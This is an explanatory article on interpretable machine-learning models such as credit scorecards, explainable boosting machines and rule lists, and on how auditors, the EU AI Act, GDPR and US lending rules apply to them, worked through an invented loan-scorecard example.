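# Interpretable models for auditing and regulatory compliance of AI systems

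## Models that can be read and the audits they face

An interpretable model is a predictive model whose workings a person can inspect and follow. The term mostly covers models for tabular data, where each row describes a person or a case and each column an attribute. Examples include points-based scorecards, short decision trees and lists of if-then rules. Lenders use them to score loan applicants, and doctors use them to estimate a patient's risk. In the strict sense, a model is intrinsically interpretable if a person can read its full decision rule and recompute its predictions without a second, explanatory model.

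An audit checks an interpretable model, or the whole process in which an organisation uses it, against a standard such as a statute or a bank's own policy. Interpretable models appeal to auditors because auditors can read the model itself. This helps more when the model is short and less when much of the decision is made outside it.

### Reading a model and explaining one

Gradient-boosted trees, a common choice when accuracy on tabular data comes first, fail the strict definition even when the code is open. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a model with 200 trees, each four splits deep. A prediction is the sum of all 200 trees' outputs. A single input, such as a reading from an exercise heart test, might appear in 30 of the trees at 15 different cut-offs, each time combined with different inputs. A doctor with the complete model file would still have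 no readable rule that explains why the model flagged a patient.

The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to the predictions near a single case. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in output when it joins the others, averaged over the orders in which the inputs could join. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may not match how the model reached its decision, whereas the explanation of an intrinsically interpretable model represents its logic exactly. *Task 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns organisations that such tools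 often work as "imperfect approximations" and that relying heavily on them may mislead. Krishnamoorthy also objects that, even if the computation were faithful, a list of how much each input contributed would still not be the model's rule.

The argument for using an interpretable model instead of explaining a black box with a second model goes back to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019). Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be equivalent to it and make it unnecessary, so every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and a reader who cannot tell which cases are wrong cannot trust it. The explanation may also use different inputs from the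 model. Because age and criminal record correlate with race in US crime data, an explanation could attribute a predicted arrest to race even when the model has no race input. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators bar any black box where an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least make its sellers report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She concedes that interpretable models require more computation and expert time. Her point about fidelity is hard to dispute, but her proposal also depends on the empirical claim that simple models usually predict about as well on structured data with meaningful inputs. Researchers disagree about this, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) still describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions.

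### The main families

Many readable models share one form:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The x's are the inputs, b₀ is a constant starting value, and each f turns one input into a number. When the outcome is a yes or no, such as default on a loan, the score is usually the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Turning that round gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

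A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a score of −2 means about 0.12. Adding c to the score multiplies the odds by e^c. In plain logistic regression, every f is a straight line, a coefficient times the input. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that logistic regression and its close relatives still dominate the modelling of default, mainly because people can interpret them. The last step, turning the probability into a decision, requires somebody to choose a threshold.

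A **scorecard** gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. People drew these up by hand long before machine learning. Rudin traces them to at least 1928 and a criminological score that counted being a "recent immigrant" against a person, which shows that a legible rule can still be objectionable. Modern credit scorecards are built with a statistical procedure, which Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) apply to a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*. They define default as a payment more than 90 days late. They then cut each input into bands and give every band a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the band's share of all good payers divided by its share of all defaulters. In their training data, 13,999 people had a monthly income of 9,900 or more, and 613 of them defaulted, a lower rate than average, so the band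 gets +0.45.

Logistic regression then finds one coefficient per input. The band's contribution to the score is its weight of evidence times that coefficient, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sets out. A final rescaling turns the contributions into points, and Poretschkin and Naeven choose a scale on which 20 points double the odds of repayment. Their sample card gives 8 points to a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late and subtracts 29 for a borrower with two or more such payments. On this scale, the 37-point difference divides the odds of repayment by about 3.6.

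An **additive model** keeps the sum but allows each f, called a shape function, to be nonlinear. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) counts a model as readable if a collection of simple plots describes it completely, and an additive model qualifies with one plot per input. Some versions add a few functions of two inputs, each of which needs a two-dimensional plot. Raising one shape function by 1 everywhere and lowering another by 1 changes both plots but leaves every prediction the same. *DNAMite* avoids this ambiguity by making each function sum to zero over the training data. Anyone comparing the curves of two additive models needs to know whether both follow the same convention.

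The **explainable boosting machine** (EBM) is an additive model that learns its shape functions by boosting small trees. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presented the first implementation, which is part of Microsoft's open-source package of the same name. Training cycles through the inputs, each time fitting a small tree on one input to the remaining error and adding a small fraction of that tree to the model. This can take as many as ten thousand iterations, according to Schwartz and colleagues. Because each of these trees uses only one input, all the trees for that input can be combined into one lookup table. The model scores a case by looking up a number for each input, adding the numbers and converting the sum into a prediction. An EBM can also detect useful pairs of inputs and give each pair its own table.

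An EBM's arithmetic is the same as a scorecard's, but with far more bands. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, Krishnamoorthy counted over 12,000 units that a reviewer would have to inspect to audit a complete EBM. That count may overstate the work, since it comes from a paper proposing a rival method and people take in a plotted curve much faster than a list of conditions. Still, such a model is too large to hold in one's head. Billa and colleagues class EBMs as *decomposable*, meaning that a person can understand them part by part, rather than *simulatable*, meaning that a person can inspect the whole model and calculate its output by hand. A curve can also be easy to read without making sense. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) warns that an expert may find no justification for what an accurate EBM has learned. It proposes training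 the full model first and then pruning or extending it on expert advice, which may reduce accuracy.

**Rule lists** and **decision trees** make predictions by testing conditions rather than adding up terms. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first match decides. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm learned from arrest records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences matches the first rule, so those offences don't affect his prediction. For this reason, Krishnamoorthy cautions that each rule has meaning only if none of the earlier ones matched.

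A decision tree splits the cases again and again by one condition at a time until each ends in a leaf with a prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves. Rudin writes the goal as a single quantity to minimise:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

If size is measured in leaves and λ is 0.01, another leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best such tree is computationally hard. Billa and colleagues found that an optimal method took up to a hundred times as long as the ordinary one, which picks each split greedily. The optimal method produces a smaller tree, which matters because, as the ICO points out, a very deep tree or a very long list loses much of its explainability.

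### A loan scorecard worked by hand

The following scorecard is a constructed example with invented numbers. It uses three characteristics to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. One of these, credit utilisation, is the share of an existing credit limit that the applicant has already drawn. The log-odds of default start at −2.0, and the lender declines anyone whose probability of default exceeds 0.20.

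| Characteristic | Band | Added to log-odds | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | under 30% | −0.6 | 30% |
| | 30–80% | 0 | 50% |
| | over 80% | +0.9 | 20% |
| Missed payments | 0 | −0.4 | 80% |
| | 1 | +0.7 | 15% |
| | 2 or more | +1.5 | 5% |
| Months at address | under 12 | +0.5 | 20% |
| | 12–60 | 0 | 40% |
| | over 60 | −0.3 | 40% |

Positive numbers here mean more risk, the reverse of the usual convention for credit points. The last column isn't used to calculate individual scores, but an auditor needs it to work out how the card affects the whole pool of applicants.

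Suppose an applicant has 85 per cent utilisation, no missed payments and 8 months at the current address. The log-odds are −2.0 + 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.5 = −1.0, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.269. The lender declines the application because this is above 0.20.

Anyone with a pocket calculator can repeat this calculation. Three bands on three characteristics allow only 27 different profiles, so an auditor could score every possible applicant in an afternoon. The auditor would learn how the model works, but the +0.5 for a recent move does not show that moving house makes people default. Mumuni and Mumuni point out that when inputs are correlated, as length of residence and payment history may well be, a coefficient no longer gives adequate information about its input's contribution.

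### The model and the system around it

The table above is the model, but the applicant deals with a larger system that includes the data that feed the table, the definition of default behind it, the threshold, the staff who act on the result and the route for an appeal. Any of these can change the decision while the table stays the same. If the threshold moves from 0.20 to 0.30, the same applicant gets the loan. If the lender's file has the wrong moving date and the true figure is 14 months, correcting it lowers the log-odds to −1.5 and the probability to 0.182, so the applicant gets the loan even at the 0.20 threshold. Reading the scorecard would not reveal this error.

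COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is based on more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one mistake. A short scorecard has fewer entries to mistype, which is an advantage separate from its readability.

Development choices also leave few traces in the finished card. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from the same data, one with bands and inputs chosen by an algorithm and the other with both chosen by human judgement. The two scored almost the same on a standard measure of ranking, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer (0.852 against 0.850), and some inputs had the same bands in both. Before building either card, the researchers removed age and number of dependants on ethical grounds. A reader of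 either card would see that age is absent but would have to look elsewhere to learn why, or whether people or an algorithm set the bands. They conclude that anyone classifying a system under EU law should examine the whole workflow, and the same applies to audits.

The conditions in which a lender uses a model can also change over time. Covariate drift is a change in who or what the lender applies the model to, for example when a new advertising campaign brings in many people who have just moved. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, for example when one missed payment comes to indicate less risk than it used to. Neither kind of drift changes the table, so detecting drift takes fresh data and separate measures.

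### Who audits and what they ask

The first auditors usually work for the organisation itself. In US banking, their current reference is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other regulators. It describes validation in terms of conceptual soundness (whether the design, assumptions and choice of data are justified), outcomes analysis (whether predictions match what later happened) and ongoing monitoring. For the loan scorecard, a validator would ask why the utilisation bands break at 30 and 80 per cent, and whether about 27 in 100 applicants who score like the one above default. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. Internal audit separately judges whether the validators' work is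 rigorous. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, but it warns that even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if people misuse it.

A conformity assessor checks whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law before it goes on the market or into use. Under the EU AI Act, the assessor is often the system's provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring. The duties for these uses take effect on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, which is an independent certifier, but providers assess the other Annex III systems themselves. A bank that builds and uses its own scorecard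 would therefore certify its own compliance, and the first outsider to read the scorecard may well be a regulator. A 2026 package of amendments also changed Article 43, and the Commission's published text does not yet include the changes.

Regulators tend to ask for records. The ICO expects an organisation to know which data it used to train the model and which to test it, to log every update and its effect on the outputs, and to be clear about who is responsible for validating explainability. An organisation that chooses a black-box model should be able to give its reasons for doing so. When the data describe people's behaviour or demographic characteristics, the ICO tells organisations to prioritise interpretable models.

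Researchers and journalists audit from outside, often with no right to see anything but a system's results, and they mostly ask whether it treats groups of people differently. The best-known case is the analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom. The formula was secret, so its journalists fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that their model, like other post-hoc approximations, may not match the original, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Anyone with the formula could have checked whether race was an input. Rudin also notes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. The journalists lacked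 that access, and an auditor who can only query a scorecard is in much the same position as one who can only query a neural network.

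## Which legal duties apply and what evidence they require

Before the lender in the constructed example can use its scorecard in the EU, it has to determine, in order, whether the law covers the tool, what role the lender has, which articles apply to that role, and what evidence each article requires. Most of the answers depend on what the lender uses the model for. The type of model matters mainly for the first question, because the EU AI Act covers only "AI systems" and a short scorecard may not be one.

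### Whether a scorecard is an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if it produces a result from typed-in data without a person specifying that result. It need not keep learning after release, and the inference can happen during development. Whether a scorecard meets the definition therefore depends on how its points were derived, not on whether they are now frozen.

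If a credit committee set the card's points from experience, the card probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, which excludes rules that people alone defined for a machine to execute. This is uncertain because the guidelines count expert systems, which encode specialists' knowledge, as AI. If a program fitted the points to past loans labelled as repaid or defaulted, the card resembles supervised learning, which the guidelines include in the definition. Their examples include a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions. An EBM or an algorithmically learned tree fits the description of supervised learning at least as well as the card does.

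However, one paragraph of the guidelines excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. Most scorecards get their weights from logistic regression, which lenders have used for decades, so a lender could read the paragraph as an exemption.

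A narrower reading has better support. The examples that follow in the guidelines are machine-learning models that speed up physics simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth, and neither makes decisions about people. The guidelines also define basic data processing as involving no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, which rules out a fitted regression. A separate exclusion for simple prediction covers tools such as one that always predicts the historical average, which could not rank applicants because it would give them all the same score. Annex III of the Act also names credit scoring as a high-risk use, and that entry would miss most of the models lenders use if logistic regression were exempt.

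Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary by lawyers on the February 2025 version, found no obvious logic in what was in and out of scope. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the same complaint in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The final version, from July 2025, still contains the passage on regression. It is not binding, it rules out any automatic list of exempt systems, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter.

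If a scorecard is not an AI system, the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply, including those on technical documentation and the right to an explanation under Article 86. Data protection, consumer credit and discrimination law still apply. Treating any card with fitted weights as covered is safer, because a lender that wrongly relies on the exemption will have an undocumented high-risk system, and a short card takes less work to document than most models. A lender that decides otherwise should keep a record of who or what set each band and weight.

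### High-risk uses and the organisation's role

Once a tool counts as an AI system, whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines for Annex III, lists the uses under point 5, including assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, except to detect fraud, and evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page also includes decisions to reduce or reclaim a payment in the benefits category. The same points table could be high-risk when it scores a person for a loan but fall outside the creditworthiness entry when it scores a company.

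A provider can sometimes argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. The loan scorecard's provider cannot make this argument, because the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them by automated processing of their personal data.

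A bank that builds and uses its own card is both provider and deployer. A bank that buys one is normally only a deployer, but it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the card or substantially modifies it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A bank also becomes a provider if it uses a vendor's card to approve loans when the card was meant for targeting advertisements.

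The vendor must then help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Providers must also have written agreements with component suppliers, but suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. A bank that trains an EBM with Microsoft's open-source package therefore cannot use this rule to get documentation from Microsoft.

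### When the duties start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The regulation's changes to Article 43 concern those products, so a lender can still assess its own scorecard.

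A scorecard already in service on 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act equates a significant design change with a substantial modification. Adding a fourth characteristic to the loan scorecard would probably qualify. Refitting the same nine weights to newer data is harder to classify, although a lender with a readable scorecard can at least show which weights changed. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their designs have not changed.

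The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. The Omnibus did not change that date, because it postponed only three sections in another chapter of the Act. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The exemption for existing systems also covers any scorecard now in service. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 therefore has a weak case.

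Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into technical steps. A provider that follows one can presume that it meets the matching requirement only after the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard. *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*, by the compliance software vendor Holistic AI, described the first AI-specific standard, prEN 18286, as still in preparation after the postponement. That standard covers quality management, meaning the provider's internal procedures. Banks can already meet most of the quality management duty by following EU rules on their internal governance. The standards bodies have separate projects for matters closer to the model, such as risk management, data quality, bias, logging and accuracy. Where no listed standard exists, the provider has to describe in its technical documentation how it met each requirement by other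 means.

### What providers and deployers must be able to show

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Article 9 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, act on them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. For the loan scorecard, the evidence might include a dated entry noting that young people move often, that the 0.5 added for a recent move could therefore count against them, and what the lender did about it. A reader could identify this risk from the scorecard alone, but would need the entry to know that the lender had considered it.

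Article 10 requires the provider to know where its training, validation and test data came from, how staff prepared them, and whether they contain biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. A finished points table shows hardly any of this. If a points table drawn up by hand counts as an AI system at all, only its test data must meet these standards, because it has no training data.

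Checking for bias may require data the lender does not normally hold, such as ethnicity. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Deployers can now use this exception too, though it does not oblige them to look for bias.

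The provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and must keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* page includes an amendment that lets smaller companies use a simplified form. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation covers the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters". A scorecard's points table largely supplies both. The documentation also covers the reasons for the main design choices, any trade-offs, and signed and dated test reports. The provider needs records from the time of development to supply these.

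Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. The Act does not require a log of every input for credit scoring, but keeping one is worthwhile. If the lender stores each applicant's inputs and the scorecard version, an auditor can recompute any past score by hand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a provider can demonstrate only by testing.

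The provider must also give users instructions that include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Under the Commission's *Article 14* page, the staff who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. An officer who can read the scorecard may notice that a strange result comes from an implausible moving date, but may still accept the result when in a hurry. The lender therefore also needs evidence that its staff have the training, time and authority to disagree with the system.

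Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review data on how the system performs after release. The plan for doing so is part of the technical documentation, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell applicants about their use of the system. A deployer of a credit-scoring system must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The Omnibus allows the deployer to reuse or cross-reference relevant parts of an existing data protection impact assessment.

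The duty to explain individual decisions also falls on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page states that people significantly affected by a decision have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that view, the lender would have to tell the declined applicant its threshold of 0.20 and whether an officer reviewed the case, in addition to providing the list of points.

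### Scores under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a scorecard that processes personal data, whether or not the scorecard is an AI system. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the people concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice has explained in two judgments how these articles apply to credit scores.

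The earlier judgment, C-634/21 (December 2023), involved a person turned down by a lender who asked SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have left a gap in protection, because the bureau could deny making a decision and the lender could not explain a formula it had never seen.

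Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent grounds, the decision-maker must also let the person contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The lender in the example comes under Article 22 if its software declines everyone above 0.20. If officers make the final decision, the useful evidence is how often and why they depart from the score, which the card does not record.

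The later judgment, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone operator that had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result might. In the constructed example, the lender could tell the declined applicant that utilisation of 80 per cent or less would have reduced the estimated probability of default from 0.269 to 0.130 and led to approval of the loan. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

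Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It is therefore likely to have limited effect alongside the GDPR, according to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. It could still matter where an officer uses a score without drawing strongly on it, since Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a further right to ask for human intervention and a clear explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Germany also planned a new section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, due to apply from November 2026, to replace scoring rules whose validity the SCHUFA case had put in doubt. The government's 2024 draft barred the use of several kinds of data in scores, including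 address data. If the wording in force contains that ban, a German lender can easily find "months at address" on its card but must still ask whether the input can stay there.

### Guidance and binding rules in the United States

SR 26-2, the model-risk guidance that the Federal Reserve issued with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and also to smaller banks that rely heavily on models or have complex ones.

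SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative" method that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce estimates from data. SR 11-7's definition did not include the word "complex". SR 26-2 also excludes simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets, and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. Once its weights are fixed, the loan scorecard is just a few additions and one exponential, so a bank might try to exclude it. But if the weights came from a regression, the card rests on statistical theory, and the better view is that it is still a model. A card with weights set by hand has a stronger case for exclusion. As under the EU definition, the answer depends largely on how the weights were set.

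The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, in their case because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators still expect banks to use their general risk management to decide the controls for any excluded tool.

SR 26-2 mentions "interpretability measures" as one possible way to assess the conceptual soundness of the models it covers. The regulators suggest that, for some models, using such measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind its design. They also consider complex models inherently riskier, which favours short scorecards. The guidance is not binding, and a bank faces no supervisory criticism for departing from it, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

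Lenders of any size must by law give reasons for refusing credit, whether they use a three-line scorecard or a neural network. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a creditor to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be "specific" and identify the main grounds, so a creditor can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored.

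### Whether the law requires an interpretable model

Together, these duties could be read as requiring interpretable models, and some of the AI Act's wording supports that reading. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* page, the aim is to address the opacity and complexity of certain systems, and deployers should be able to understand how a system works. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

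The operative wording is weaker. Article 13 is about interpreting the output, not the whole model, and it requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency". The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have no such ability. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which easily covers post-hoc explanations. The 2026 amendments also list image analysis and generative AI among the kinds of AI that independent certifiers may apply to assess, which suggests that the Act's transparency rules do not prohibit these systems.

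The law therefore does not require an intrinsically interpretable model, but its wording on accuracy provides the better argument for using one. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and the commentary on Regulation B requires reasons based on the factors actually scored. Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, and an explanation that is wrong for one applicant may breach the duty owed to that person. A lender using a black box can still comply, but it needs evidence that its explanations match the model in individual cases. With a scorecard, the lender can derive the reasons from the score itself and only has to put them in words the applicant understands.

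### Duties, evidence and the value of a readable model

The table below applies to a lender that both builds and uses its scorecard. The EU rows assume the scorecard is a high-risk AI system whose decisions are automated.

| Duty | Evidence | Does a readable model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the tool (AI Act, Articles 3 and 6) | Record of who or what set the bands and weights; intended purpose | Little: the finished card does not show how it arose |
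| Manage risks (Article 9) | Dated risk entries, actions taken, tests against preset thresholds | Partly: inputs that may cause harm are easy to spot |
| Govern data (Article 10) | Origin, selection and preparation of data; bias checks | Little: the card names the inputs but not the people in the data |
| Document the system (Article 11, Annex IV) | Technical file, kept up to date | Yes for the logic and weights; no for design reasons and test reports |
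| Keep logs (Article 12) | Automatic event records, ideally with inputs and model version | Yes, if the log holds the inputs: an auditor can recompute each score |
| Inform and support users (Articles 13 and 14) | Instructions, staff training, records of overrides | Yes for interpreting scores; no for preventing over-reliance |
| Ensure accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Test results, security measures | Little: accuracy requires outcome data |
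| Monitor after release (Article 72) | Monitoring plan, results and corrective actions | Partly: it helps to locate a problem, but new data must reveal it |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Assessment before first use, covering the people affected and the oversight | Partly: it shows the criteria but not their effects on people |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Account of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Yes for the score; no for what staff did with it |
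| Justify and explain automated decisions (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Legal ground, plain explanation, route to human review | Yes for the explanation; no for the legal ground or the review |
| Give reasons for refusing credit (US Regulation B) | Timely notice with specific and accurate reasons | Yes: the reasons can come directly from the score |
| Manage model risk (US SR 26-2, not binding) | Validation of the design, comparison with outcomes, monitoring | Yes for the design; little for outcomes and monitoring |

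## Choosing a model that an auditor can read

The law rarely prescribes a type of model, so the lender has to weigh the documentation and explanation work a readable model saves against any accuracy it loses. The reliable way to measure that loss is to fit a readable model and a good opaque one to the same data and compare their accuracy. Published comparisons give a rough idea of the loss, but results vary too much between datasets for them to replace the lender's own test.

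### Measuring the gap

The team should train both models on the same cases, test them on the same unseen cases, and put similar effort into tuning each. For loans, the test cases should be more recent than the training cases, because the lender will use the model on future applicants. The usual summary of performance is the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repay. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but the lender uses only one.

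Comparing the models at that threshold is more useful. Suppose the lender tests the loan scorecard and an opaque boosted-tree model on 10,000 past loans (the numbers are invented). At its 0.20 threshold, the scorecard would approve 8,500 loans, so the lender sets the boosted-tree model's threshold to approve 8,500 too. The models agree on 8,200 approvals. Of the 300 loans that only the scorecard approves, 60 defaulted, compared with 37 of the 300 that only the boosted-tree model approves. The boosted-tree model would therefore have avoided 23 defaults, with a margin of error of about 18, so the true reduction is probably between 5 and 41.

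If a default costs €2,000 on average, 23 fewer defaults save €46,000. The lender can compare this saving with the cost of showing that post-hoc explanations match the opaque model for individual applicants. A hospital might judge the same gap differently if each error were a missed diagnosis.

The 600 disputed loans may also show how to improve the scorecard. If many of them involve both a recent move and a missed payment, one extra term for that combination might close most of the gap. However, the test uses past loans, which include only people the lender accepted, so it can't show which model would do better on the applicants the lender used to decline.

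The team should record the data and split, the settings it tried, the gap with its margin of error, and the reason for its choice. It helps to write down the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether the team set that limit to suit the model it preferred.

### Evidence from tabular data

Billa and colleagues compared 16 methods for building readable models on 216 datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. The task was to predict a quantity in 137 of the datasets and a yes-or-no answer in the other 79. EBMs ranked first at predicting quantities, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom.

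For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, but the results of most other methods overlapped too much to rank. The researchers also tried to predict which method would win from features of the dataset, such as its size and the balance between the two outcomes. This worked when the outcome was a quantity but mostly failed for yes-or-no outcomes. Loan default is a yes-or-no outcome, so a lender should try several families of readable models.

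That study included no opaque models, so it can't show whether readable models predict less well. Krishnamoorthy compared readable and opaque models on 12 medical datasets while testing a new design, the source-disjoint tree ensemble. The method first grows a few shallow trees, and each original input may appear in only one of them. It then discards the trees' provisional values and fits new weights for all the leaves together, using a logistic regression that sets many weights to zero. A case's score is the sum of one leaf weight from each tree, plus some separate terms.

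The table shows averages over the 12 datasets, with medians in brackets. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees, and RuleFit produces a weighted collection of if-then rules.

| Model | AUC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions used per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint trees | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279 |
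| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 29 |

The EBM had a higher AUC than XGBoost on nine of the 12 datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. This is limited evidence that a readable model can be as accurate as a less readable one, because 11 of the datasets have fewer than 600 cases, which gives a flexible model little to learn from. On the one large dataset, 11,500 brain-wave recordings, XGBoost was slightly ahead, at 0.995 against 0.991.

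Readable models do less well in larger benchmarks. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. They tested 16 models, including EBMs and linear models. Two neural networks and two kinds of boosted trees took the first four places in the main ranking.

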